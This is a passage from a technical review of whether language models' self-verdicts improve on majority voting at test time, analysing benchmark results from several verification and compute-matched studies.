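It then checks each solution 50 times. Each check is a long conversation in which the model breaks the solution into small self-contained claims, rewrites it as a formal proof and goes through the proof sentence by sentence, listing anything suspicious. For each suspicious claim, the model works out whether the final answer depends on the claim and tries to prove it. If the model can't prove the claim, it corrects the claim and sees whether the answer changes. Only an error that changes the answer or breaks the argument counts as fatal. The solution's score is the share of checks that find no fatal error.

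If several solutions then nearly tie for the top score, the model compares them in pairs. It looks for where two solutions start to disagree and decides which is right at that point. The solution that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer. The full procedure takes 10,000 checks per question, which cost about $650 for a hard competition problem at the time. On most benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues cut this by about 70% with a first round of ten checks that removed weak solutions.

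The rewriting step was added because step-by-step reasoning helps a model solve a problem but is harder to check than a formal proof. With rewriting, 20 checks per solution rejected 14% of correct solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones on hard MATH problems. Without it, the figures were 16% and 18%. The difference was larger on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the figures were 7% and 7% with rewriting and 11% and 12% without, but that test covered only six problems.

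With rewriting, these rates give likelihood ratios of about 5 on MATH and 13 on AIME, compared with 1.6 or less for the self-checking solvers in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. The ratios pool solutions to different questions, so they may partly reflect an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same question.

### How much the verdicts added

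The table shows the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of recent questions chosen to reduce the chance that models saw them in training. Its reasoning questions are logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Verdicts | Coverage | Verdicts' share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 17% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 55% |
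| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 65% |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 57% |

On MATH, majority voting added 34 correct answers and self-judgment added another 7. On LiveBench Reasoning, voting added 12 and self-judgment another 22. Voting over 1,000 samples did not close the gap, with 460 correct answers on MATH, 120 on LiveBench Math, 73 on LiveBench Reasoning and 3 on AIME.

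Each score comes from a single run, but the totals limit how much of the gain from the verdicts could be luck. On LiveBench Reasoning, the verdicts could have corrected at most 62 of the vote's wrong answers, and they would then have made 40 of its right answers wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and fewer changes with the same net gain would be stronger evidence. The MATH gain meets that 5% threshold only if the verdicts made no more than one right answer wrong. The AIME gain would miss it even with four corrections and no losses, because a split that uneven happens by chance one time in eight.

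The gain on LiveBench Reasoning was spread over all three types of puzzle, with 8, 6 and 8 more correct answers. On LiveBench Math, competition problems accounted for 12 of the 17 additional correct answers. Using the verdicts gave one fewer correct answer on a task that asks for a list of formula numbers to fill the gaps in a proof, a format that does not suit the rewriting step.

On MATH, comparing near-tied solutions in pairs added ten correct answers, more than self-judgment's seven-question gain over the vote. Taking the highest-scoring solution without these comparisons gave 457 correct answers, three fewer than the vote. The comparisons may also let agreement between samples influence the choice of answer again. They supplied most of the gain on LiveBench Math as well, but a smaller share on the other two benchmarks.

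The split between gains from voting and gains from self-judgment also varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, answered 65 LiveBench Reasoning questions correctly with one sample, 84 with majority voting and 84 with self-judgment. Self-judgment therefore added nothing beyond voting, although it had accounted for 65% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain on the same benchmark. On MATH, it accounted for 5 of the 38 additional questions Flash answered correctly.

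When Flash judged Pro's solutions, the scores were 456, 119, 84 and 7, lower on every benchmark than when Pro judged them itself. On MATH, Flash's judging got four fewer questions right than the vote over Pro's solutions, although Zhao and colleagues write that this combination always matches or exceeds the vote.

### A correct answer that appeared once

One AIME problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) add up to 300 and also satisfy

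a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

The two conditions imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100 and the other two add up to 200. There are 201 ways to split 200 and three positions for the 100, which gives 3 × 201 = 603. This counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 603 − 2 = 601.

Gemini found the correct answer in one of 200 attempts. The table shows the scores for that solution and for the four most common wrong answers that scored above 0.35 and had more than ten samples.

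| Final answer | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

To select the correct answer, the rule had to ignore how many samples gave each answer. A majority vote returns 1, and more samples would only make that more certain, because the model gives this answer more than half the time. A verdict-weighted vote would almost certainly fail too, because the correct answer's total weight is 0.98, and the 124 samples that answered 1 would outweigh it unless their scores averaged less than 0.008.

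This problem may also be unusually easy to check. Someone who finds only (100, 100, 100) will answer 1, and one more triple, such as (100, 0, 200), is enough to show that this is wrong, although counting all the triples is harder.

The judge probably did not solve the question itself, a possibility that also arose with gpt-oss-120b and that *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) raises for video questions. Gemini reached 601 in 0.5% of its attempts, yet 49 of 50 checks accepted the solution that gave it, so seeing the solution must have helped.

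The same argument applies less firmly to whole benchmarks. If each check just solved the question again in the usual way, the verdicts would tend to favour the answer that had already won the vote. But the checks were much longer and more careful than the original attempts. A vote over solutions written with equal care might have recovered some of the gain, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

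If the model solves the problem once in 200 attempts on average, a new batch of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no correct solution. Even when one is present, a good verifier can miss it. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model to check mathematical solutions and gave it 256 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2025. For four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct, and the verifier identified it for just one of the four. The other three required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model the verifier was built from.

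### Why more samples can make judging easier

Each extra wrong solution gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, so larger batches should be harder to judge. Overall accuracy does not show whether this happens, because coverage also rises with batch size. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions where at least one of the k samples was correct, and kept the number of checks per solution at 50.

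On these questions, a judge that chose at random would get worse as k grew. If 10% of the model's samples are correct, its accuracy would be

0.1 / (1 − 0.9^k)

which is 53% with two samples, 15% with ten and about 10% with 50. Gemini's accuracy rose instead. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling, because adding samples improved verification without any change to the verifier.

They attribute it to differences in quality among correct solutions. A solution can reach the right answer but skip a step, and a strict check may reject it. A larger batch is more likely to contain a rigorous correct solution. Suppose one correct solution in four is rigorous and scores 0.95, the others score 0.6, and the best wrong solution scores 0.8. The judge then picks a correct solution 25% of the time when the batch contains one, 68% when it contains four, and 94% when it contains ten.

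This example assumes that the best wrong score stays at 0.8. Larger batches also contain more convincing mistakes, so the outcome depends on whether correct or wrong solutions reach the top scores more often. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports the opposite trend for a verifier that scores solutions without writing out a check. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of its top-scored solution soon levelled off and then fell as samples were added. Methods that combined the scores with the vote stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points above the plain vote from 2 to 128 samples.

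The choice of questions also favours implicit scaling. To reduce noise, Zhao and colleagues removed every question that a 200-sample vote answered correctly. On these questions, verdicts can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Selecting answers by score alone finished below the vote on MATH, so it must have got at least three of them wrong.

They also removed questions for which 50 samples would very probably be all correct or all incorrect. This may have excluded some of the hardest questions, which enter the analysis only when k is large. The plotted results average 20 repetitions, but every repetition reuses the same 200 solutions per question, so the averaging doesn't remove chance variation in those solutions.

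There is therefore good evidence that extra samples improved the model's verdicts on questions that majority voting gets wrong. The evidence is weaker for questions in general, although overall accuracy kept rising on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning after the accuracy of majority voting levelled off.

### Newer models

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from September 2024, before most developers trained their models to reason at length. Reasoning models tend to be better judges. Zhao and colleagues used a short prompt to ask other models to judge difficult solutions left over from their experiments. GPT-4o approved 77% of the correct solutions and 69% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview approved all the correct solutions and 31% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3.2.

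But reasoning models also catch more mistakes while solving, so fewer are left to correct with a later verdict. With one answer per question, o1-preview got 95 of the LiveBench Reasoning questions right, almost as many as Gemini 1.5 Pro got with 200 samples per question and its own verdicts. Lu and colleagues add that reasoning training can strengthen a model's bias towards solutions that resemble its own.

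None of the later experiments below repeats the full procedure, and only some report all three accuracies needed to calculate the split. The first two rows show the split for the Qwen3 models that Toshniwal and colleagues tested with eight samples. The third row uses Shi and Jin's trained verifier.

| Solver | Judge | One sample | Vote | Verdicts | Verdicts' share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
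| Qwen3-4B | Itself | 58.5% | 67.5% | 67.1% | Below zero |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 61.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trained verifier | 54.2% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 46% |

On competition mathematics, self-judgment accounts for a smaller share of the accuracy gain for the Qwen3 models than the 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This could reflect a real change in the models, but the Qwen3 results also used far fewer samples and judgments, and the Gemini figure is based on 15 problems.

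Shi and Jin trained the verifier on labelled solutions, so the third row is not evidence of self-judgment. The training raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%. They also tried Zhao and colleagues' rule of returning the solution with the best average score. Averaging the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer, with a small penalty for answers with few checks, worked better when each solution had only a few checks or when there were very many solutions.

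Two experiments from 2026 compare self-verdicts with a vote but do not report single-sample accuracy. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B score 12 of its own solutions one at a time. Guan and Du, besides their tests with separate judges, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each judge eight of their own solutions. In the pointwise version, the model approved or rejected each solution on five aspects, such as logical soundness, and in the pairwise version it compared solutions on the same aspects in a knockout tournament. HMMT is a mathematics competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard academic questions.

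| Model and questions | Vote | Pointwise verdicts | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B, GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 26.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME | 88.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HMMT | 37.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HLE | 8.0% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
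| GPT-5-mini, AIME | 53.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, HMMT | 25.8% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 10.0% | 10.7% | 11.3% |

Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own outputs. The pairwise results contradict this as a general claim, since both of Guan and Du's models beat the vote on all three sets. In mathematics, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only three problems out of 150 on AIME and one out of 93 on HMMT. GPT-5-mini gained 17 and 9, but its vote scores are low for a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned little when answering and done some of the missing reasoning while judging.

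Zhao and colleagues also found that pairwise judging worked better than pointwise judging on MATH. So did Singh and colleagues, who had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct each judge 16 of their own solutions to HMMT problems. Pairwise judging was 10.0 points more accurate for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points more accurate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the study's baselines did not include majority voting.

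Comparing solutions does not always beat majority voting, and the judge's instructions also matter. Guan and Du had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge HLE solutions written by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking Flash five times per match which solution was better gave 43.3% accuracy, below the 48.0% from majority voting. Asking once per match about each of five aspects gave 49.7%.

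## Votes and verdicts at equal computing cost

The experiments described so far gave voting and judging the same samples, but judging also used computing power that could have produced more votes. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used far more computing power for judging than for the voting they compared it with. Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods using the same amount of computing power for each.

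### What a check costs

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes. Suppose a solution is T tokens long, a check is λ times as long, and each of S solutions gets V checks. The total is then 2PTS(1 + λV) operations. Dividing by 2PT, the cost of one solution, gives

C(S, V) = S(1 + λV)

which is the number of votes the same computing power would buy. With λ = 2 and V = 32, each solution costs as much as 65 votes, so writing and checking 64 solutions costs as much as 4,160 votes.

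Singhi and colleagues set λ from token limits rather than measured lengths. They allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check by a fine-tuned verifier, so λ was 2. For models that they only prompted to check solutions, the two limits were equal, so λ was 1. The formula also omits the computation needed to read a solution before checking it.

### Results on the same budget

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A fine-tuned copy of the same model checked each solution up to 32 times, and the solution with the best average score became the answer.

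Singhi and colleagues found that verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each solution came with 32 checks, so verification used about 16 times as much compute. When they included other numbers of checks, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. It beat voting's best result by 3.8 points with 128 times the compute, which is about the ratio between the largest search, equivalent to 16,640 votes, and the 128 votes at which voting levelled off.

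The other tests followed the same pattern.

| Model and questions | Verifier | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
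| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | Prompted | Not given | 2.5 points | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |

Many of these gains amount to only a few problems. On 128 MATH problems, a gain of 3.8 points is about five problems and a gain of 1.7 points is about two. A gain of 2.5 points is one or two of the 64 GPQA questions, and less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems.

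Verification helped most on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A rise from 40% to 52% would count as a 30% improvement, but the same 12-point rise on an easy set where voting scored 80% would count as 15%.

Single checks were noisy, and good results usually took at least 32 per solution. When Llama-3.1-8B was only prompted to check, it needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy as the fine-tuned version. As the compute budget grows, it is best to increase both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, but to increase solutions faster. For the fine-tuned Llama, the best split at ten times the budget had about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

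Other comparisons at equal compute have not favoured checking either. Mirzaei found that small Qwen2.5 models did better by drawing more samples than by using the same number of tokens to criticise their own work. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has Qwen3-14B judge each step, and may decline to answer. On 100 GPQA questions, the system generated about as many tokens as eight ordinary solutions. It answered 35% of the questions and was right on 87.6% of those. An eight-sample vote that answered only when enough samples agreed also answered 35%, and was right on 82.9% of those. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so either method could be better.

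The system of Gupta and colleagues used as many tokens as eight solutions if only written tokens are counted, but as many as 19 if the tokens its judges read are included. Voting with 30 samples used about 1.6 times that larger total, answered 41% of the questions, and was right on 92.7% of those it answered.

### What the comparison settles

These results mostly favour voting for deployment. Few applications have enough compute for thousands of samples per question, and below that level, extra votes usually improved accuracy more than self-judgment did for the same compute.

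A loss to voting at a small budget is weak evidence about whether verdicts carry information that votes lack. The compute for 65 votes covers one solution with 32 checks, and even a flawless judge can't improve on a single candidate. Large budgets are a better test because voting settles on the model's most probable answer, and beyond about 128 samples further votes changed almost nothing. If verification rises above that level, the extra accuracy must come from the verdicts, however much compute they used, because no number of votes would have reached it. For QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, Singhi and colleagues assumed rather than measured that voting would stay flat at larger budgets, though this is a fairly safe assumption.

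To train the fine-tuned verifiers, Singhi and colleagues showed GPT-4o the correct solutions to MATH training problems and had it write checks of attempted solutions. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Llama and Qwen therefore learned to judge from a stronger model that had seen the answers, so their verdicts rely partly on outside information. Only the three tests with prompted verifiers in the table measure self-judgment alone. All three show gains, but each gain is about two problems or fewer, which is weak evidence that a model's verdicts add anything to its votes without this fine-tuning.

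### Scoring without written reasoning

Most of the compute used to check a solution goes into writing out the check. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* avoids that writing by using a 1.5B model that reads a solution and outputs a single number. Scoring 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2025 added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Having Shi and Jin's trained verifier, Heimdall, write one check of each solution would have added about 155%.

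| How the answer was picked, 32 samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Top-scored solution | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Verdict-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Since 2% of the computing budget is too little to generate one extra sample, the two methods were compared at close to equal compute. The gains are small, though, and 2.2 points on AIME is less than one problem.

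The paper's headline result is much larger, a lead of 15.3 points over written verification on AIME 2025 when both methods had 13.8 minutes per problem. By the paper's timings, written verification could only produce one solution and check it twice in that time, so it had no alternatives to choose from. The weighted vote could use 16 solutions. Most of the lead therefore probably came from having more votes, and a plain vote would have gained most of it too. At 15.7 minutes, when written verification had four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. Written verification became the better choice above a budget of about 35 solutions.

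The small scoring model was trained on labelled solutions, so its scores are outside verdicts. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a trained score with an untrained self-verdict on the same samples. For the trained score, they added to the solver a small set of weights that are active only during scoring. The solver reuses the internal results it stored while writing, so scoring requires processing only one more token. For the self-verdict, they asked the unmodified solver "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes". They also included *DeepConf*, which relies on token probabilities.

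The table shows accuracy with 128 samples. All three scores were used to discard the lower-scoring half of the samples and weight the remaining votes.

| Solver and questions | Plain vote | *DeepConf* | Self-verdict | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
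| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 28.4% | 31.9% | 32.7% | 33.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 41.8% | 44.8% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

On average, the trained score gained 5.1 points over the plain vote, *DeepConf* gained 1.8, and the self-verdict gained 1.5, nearly all of it in two of the six settings. Asking these models whether they were right was therefore no more useful than measuring how confidently they had written.

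Zhuang and colleagues also used the trained score to stop weak solutions early, which cut the number of tokens by up to 90%. The best early-stopping scheme for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 scored 67.0%, compared with 60.3% for one sample and 75.4% for the full vote. A vote over about 13 complete samples would have used roughly the same amount of computation as this scheme, but their main results do not include one.

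Scores that take little compute to produce seem to work best as weights in a vote. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the weighted vote was on average more than 10 points more accurate than returning the single top-scored solution with the same compute. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a design for devices with little memory that also weights votes by score, using one small scoring layer added to the solver.

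### Making fewer checks

A check can change the outcome only when the samples disagree, so the procedure in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* saves compute by skipping questions on which they agree. It also saves compute by checking all the candidates in a single call.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) also reduces the number of solutions generated. A trained 8B verifier scores two solutions, and the solver writes more only if the verifier judges both wrong. Accuracy was similar to that of voting with larger batches, and token use ranged from a third of voting's to the same amount. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, the method scored 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that voting used. However, voting always used its full batch in this comparison. Komiyama and colleagues showed that voting can also stop early, so some of the saving may be possible without a verifier.

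When a model compares solutions in pairs, the choice of pairs affects accuracy. Singh and colleagues first compare every solution with a few others, then use the remaining comparisons on pairs with similar scores. On a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with this method and 72.5% with the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

### Tasks where checking is cheaper than solving

In mathematics, a written check is often at least as long as a solution. In searches for information, checking an answer can take less work than finding it. One question in BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in its series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, while checking a suggested title takes a few.

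Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured compute by how many times a model used its search tool. On BrowseComp, the open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one, so λ was about 0.24. Starting from a vote over eight attempts, they spent extra searches either on more attempts or on having the same model check the original eight.

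| How the extra searches were used | Extra searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, vote over 8 attempts | 0 | 35.7% |
| Vote over 32 attempts | About 560 | 40.8% |
| Verdict-weighted vote over the first 8 | About 100 | 45% |

Checking improved accuracy more than voting did, with less than a fifth as many searches. The totals suggest that the advantage per check was smaller than the averages imply, since the 24 additional attempts used 560 searches, or about 23 per attempt, and the eight checks used 100, or about 12 per check. The final difference between the two methods is also only about four questions out of 100.

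The result is better evidence for the value of looking things up than for self-judgment. GLM-4.5 could search the web while checking its own answers, so some of the evidence behind its verdicts came from outside the model. Whether checking takes much less work than answering also depends on the task. On GAIA, a set of general questions for AI assistants, the model K2 used its search tool 6.2 times to answer and 5.8 times to check. Zeng and colleagues did not use a verifier on a fourth set, xbench-DeepSearch, because checking its answers was nearly as hard as finding them.

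## Models trained to judge their own answers

Most models that judged their own answers in earlier experiments had little training in checking solutions, so their poor judgments may reflect a lack of training rather than a lack of ability. Researchers can test this by training a model to judge solutions already labeled right or wrong.

### Early trained verifiers

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a solver and a verifier from the same Llama 2 model. In each of three rounds, the solver wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. The right ones became training data for the next solver. The verifier learned from pairs of one right and one wrong solution, which taught it to assign a higher probability to the right one. That probability served as a solution's score.

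On GSM8K, the 7B verifier's top-scored solution was right more often than the majority vote, although its lead began to shrink beyond 64 samples. PaLM's probabilities had been almost useless for choosing between its solutions, so the verifier's advantage probably came from training on labelled pairs. Weighting a vote by the verifier's scores gave no further improvement.

A verifier can also be trained to write out its assessment. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma models to write a critique of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Each solution's score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques. When a 9B verifier chose among 16 solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. Weighting a vote among the solutions by these scores raised accuracy only slightly further,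 to 93.5%.

The Gemma verifiers judged Gemini's solutions rather than their own, but they were trained on critiques that Gemini had written with access to a correct solution. After this training, all three sizes of verifier, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, judged solutions better than Gemini did with only a prompt.

### Training one model to solve and judge

Tan and colleagues, at Meta, trained a single model for both jobs. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B writes its reasoning and an answer, followed by a short critique and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The training had three stages, each continuing from the last:

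1. The model continued passages of web text and learned to imitate critiques of its continuations written by gpt-oss-120b.
2. It solved mathematics problems from a set of 14,116, and a program rewarded correct answers. It still imitated gpt-oss-120b's critiques.
3. The program rewarded the model's own verdicts as well as its answers. A verdict earned 1 if it matched the program's check and 0 if it didn't, and a critique without a verdict cost 0.1.

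In the third stage, the model judged one correct and one wrong solution from the eight it had written for each problem. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, it judged none of them. Without this balance, a model that solves most problems could earn nearly the full reward by approving everything. In a related safety experiment, unbalanced training produced a model that called fewer than 10% of test examples unsafe, although the test set was balanced.

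For the final tests, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and judged each solution eight times. A solution's score was the share of verdicts that approved it, with a missing verdict counting as half an approval. Tan and colleagues calculated four accuracies from the same eight solutions. AMC23 is a set of American competition problems from 2023, and OlympiadBench contains harder, olympiad-level problems.

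| Questions | One sample | Top-scored solution | Majority vote | Verdict-weighted vote | Verdicts' share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.3% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 17% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 10% |
| AMC23 | 24.4% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 30.8% | 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.0% | 36.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 16% |

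The last column shows the verdict gain as defined earlier, which is the accuracy that verdicts added beyond the vote. It ranges from 0.7 to 2.6 points. The largest gain, on AMC23, appears to be a single problem, since all the selection scores on that set are multiples of 1/39. The 2.2 points on MATH-500 are a net gain of 11 problems, which would be significant at the 5% level only if the weighting changed no more than seven right answers to wrong ones. The gain on GPQA Diamond is two questions, and the model's verdicts there were right only 51.8% of the time, so this gain is probably luck. Still, all five differences are positive, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if gains and losses were equally likely.

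Part of the benefit came from solving problems more accurately. A version trained from the same starting point but only to solve problems was 1.4 to 7.1 points less accurate with one sample. That version also had fewer stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to judge caused the improvement.

On MATH-500, the median critique had 84 tokens and the median solution 815, so the λ in Singhi and colleagues' compute formula is about 0.1. Eight solutions with eight verdicts each therefore took about as much compute as 15 votes. Tan and colleagues did not test a 15-vote majority. It might well have been as accurate as the verdicts, because extra votes considerably improved another Llama-3.1-8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 in tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues. On OlympiadBench, the solutions were much longer but the critiques were not, so the same procedure took only about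 as much compute as ten votes, and extra votes are less likely to explain the 1.8-point gain.

### How the order changes the credit

The gains from verdicts and voting overlap, so each one's share of the total depends on which is credited first. On MATH-500, verdicts alone added 8.6 points and voting alone added 10.8. Those gains sum to 19.4 points, 6.4 more than the 13.0 gained by using both. Either source could have supplied those 6.4 points without the other. The same calculation for all five sets of questions divides each total gain into three parts: what only verdicts supplied, what only voting supplied, and what either could have supplied.

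| Questions | Total gain | Needs the vote | Either source | Needs the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 7.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| AMC23 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Depending on the order, the verdicts account for 17% or 66% of the gain on MATH-500, 10% or 60% on GSM8K, and 41% or all of it on AMC23. One compromise is to average the verdicts' share across the two orders. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is 5.4 of the 13.0 points on MATH-500. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but no measurement could show that it is the right one.

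The better order depends on the question. The last column is the relevant one for a developer who already takes votes and is considering adding verdicts. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can tell its right solutions from its wrong ones should also count the shared part, because the judge saw one solution at a time and had no access to the vote count. Some of the shared part may still come from the judge solving the problem again and arriving at its usual answer.

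The verdicts alone did worse than the vote on four of the five sets, perhaps partly because of tied scores. On GSM8K, the judge approved 95.5% of correct solutions and 54.7% of wrong ones, so several solutions to the same problem must often have tied for the top score. The procedure then returned whichever came first.

Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 for the untrained solvers in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Self-checking lowered accuracy there because one pair of verdicts could overturn a majority. A majority is harder to overturn in a weighted vote, because an answer with half as many votes as its rival needs more than twice the average score to win. Weak verdicts can therefore change the result of a close vote, but rarely that of a clear one. If the scores on a GSM8K problem matched the average approval rates, three correct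 solutions would narrowly outweigh five wrong ones that agree, by 2.87 to 2.74, but two correct solutions would lose to six wrong ones, by 1.91 to 3.28.

The next table shows how the verdicts changed during training, averaged over the five sets of questions.

| After training on | Top-scored solution minus one sample | Weighted vote minus plain vote |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of web text | +2.1 points | +1.4 points |
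| Critiques of mathematics | +3.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Rewards for correct verdicts | +5.4 points | +1.7 points |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that weighting the vote helped on only two sets before the final stage and on all five after it. They take this to mean that a verdict that merely correlates with correctness is not yet reliable enough to weight votes. However, weighting had already helped on four sets after the first stage, when the verdicts were weakest. The verdicts' own accuracy gain rose steadily, but the extra gain over voting did not, and much of its variation may be noise.

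### Questions on which most samples are wrong

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* separates questions that most samples get wrong from those that most get right. Its solver is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A second copy of the solver learns to write the reasoning that would lead to a given answer.

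To judge a solution, this inverse model reads the problem and the solver's answer, then measures how probable the solver's reasoning is:

score = (1/n) log q(reasoning | problem, answer)

Here q is the probability the inverse model assigns and n is the number of tokens. Training penalized the model if the average score of correct solutions did not exceed that of wrong ones by a set margin. The inverse model began as a copy of the solver, but it learned to judge solutions by training on known answers.

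The test used 32 samples per question and included only questions with both right and wrong samples. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

| Questions | Number | Random sample | Majority vote | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most samples wrong | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, most samples right | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
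| GSM8K, most samples wrong | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, most samples right | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model got about 27 more questions right than the vote where most samples were wrong, and about 23 fewer where most were right. Its overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 75.4% for the vote, a difference well within chance. Verdicts that improve accuracy only slightly can therefore still contain a good deal of information the vote lacks, but with too many errors to replace it. Someone choosing an answer can't tell which group a question belongs to without knowing which samples are right. A weighted vote might keep some of both advantages, but the paper does not test one.

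The Countdown result is much larger but matters less beyond that task. A program can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, so a trained judge isn't needed. Majority voting is also a weak baseline here. Different expressions can reach the target, which may split the correct votes, and choosing the sample with the shortest reasoning scored 86.9%, compared with 75.3% for majority voting.

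### Choosing safe continuations

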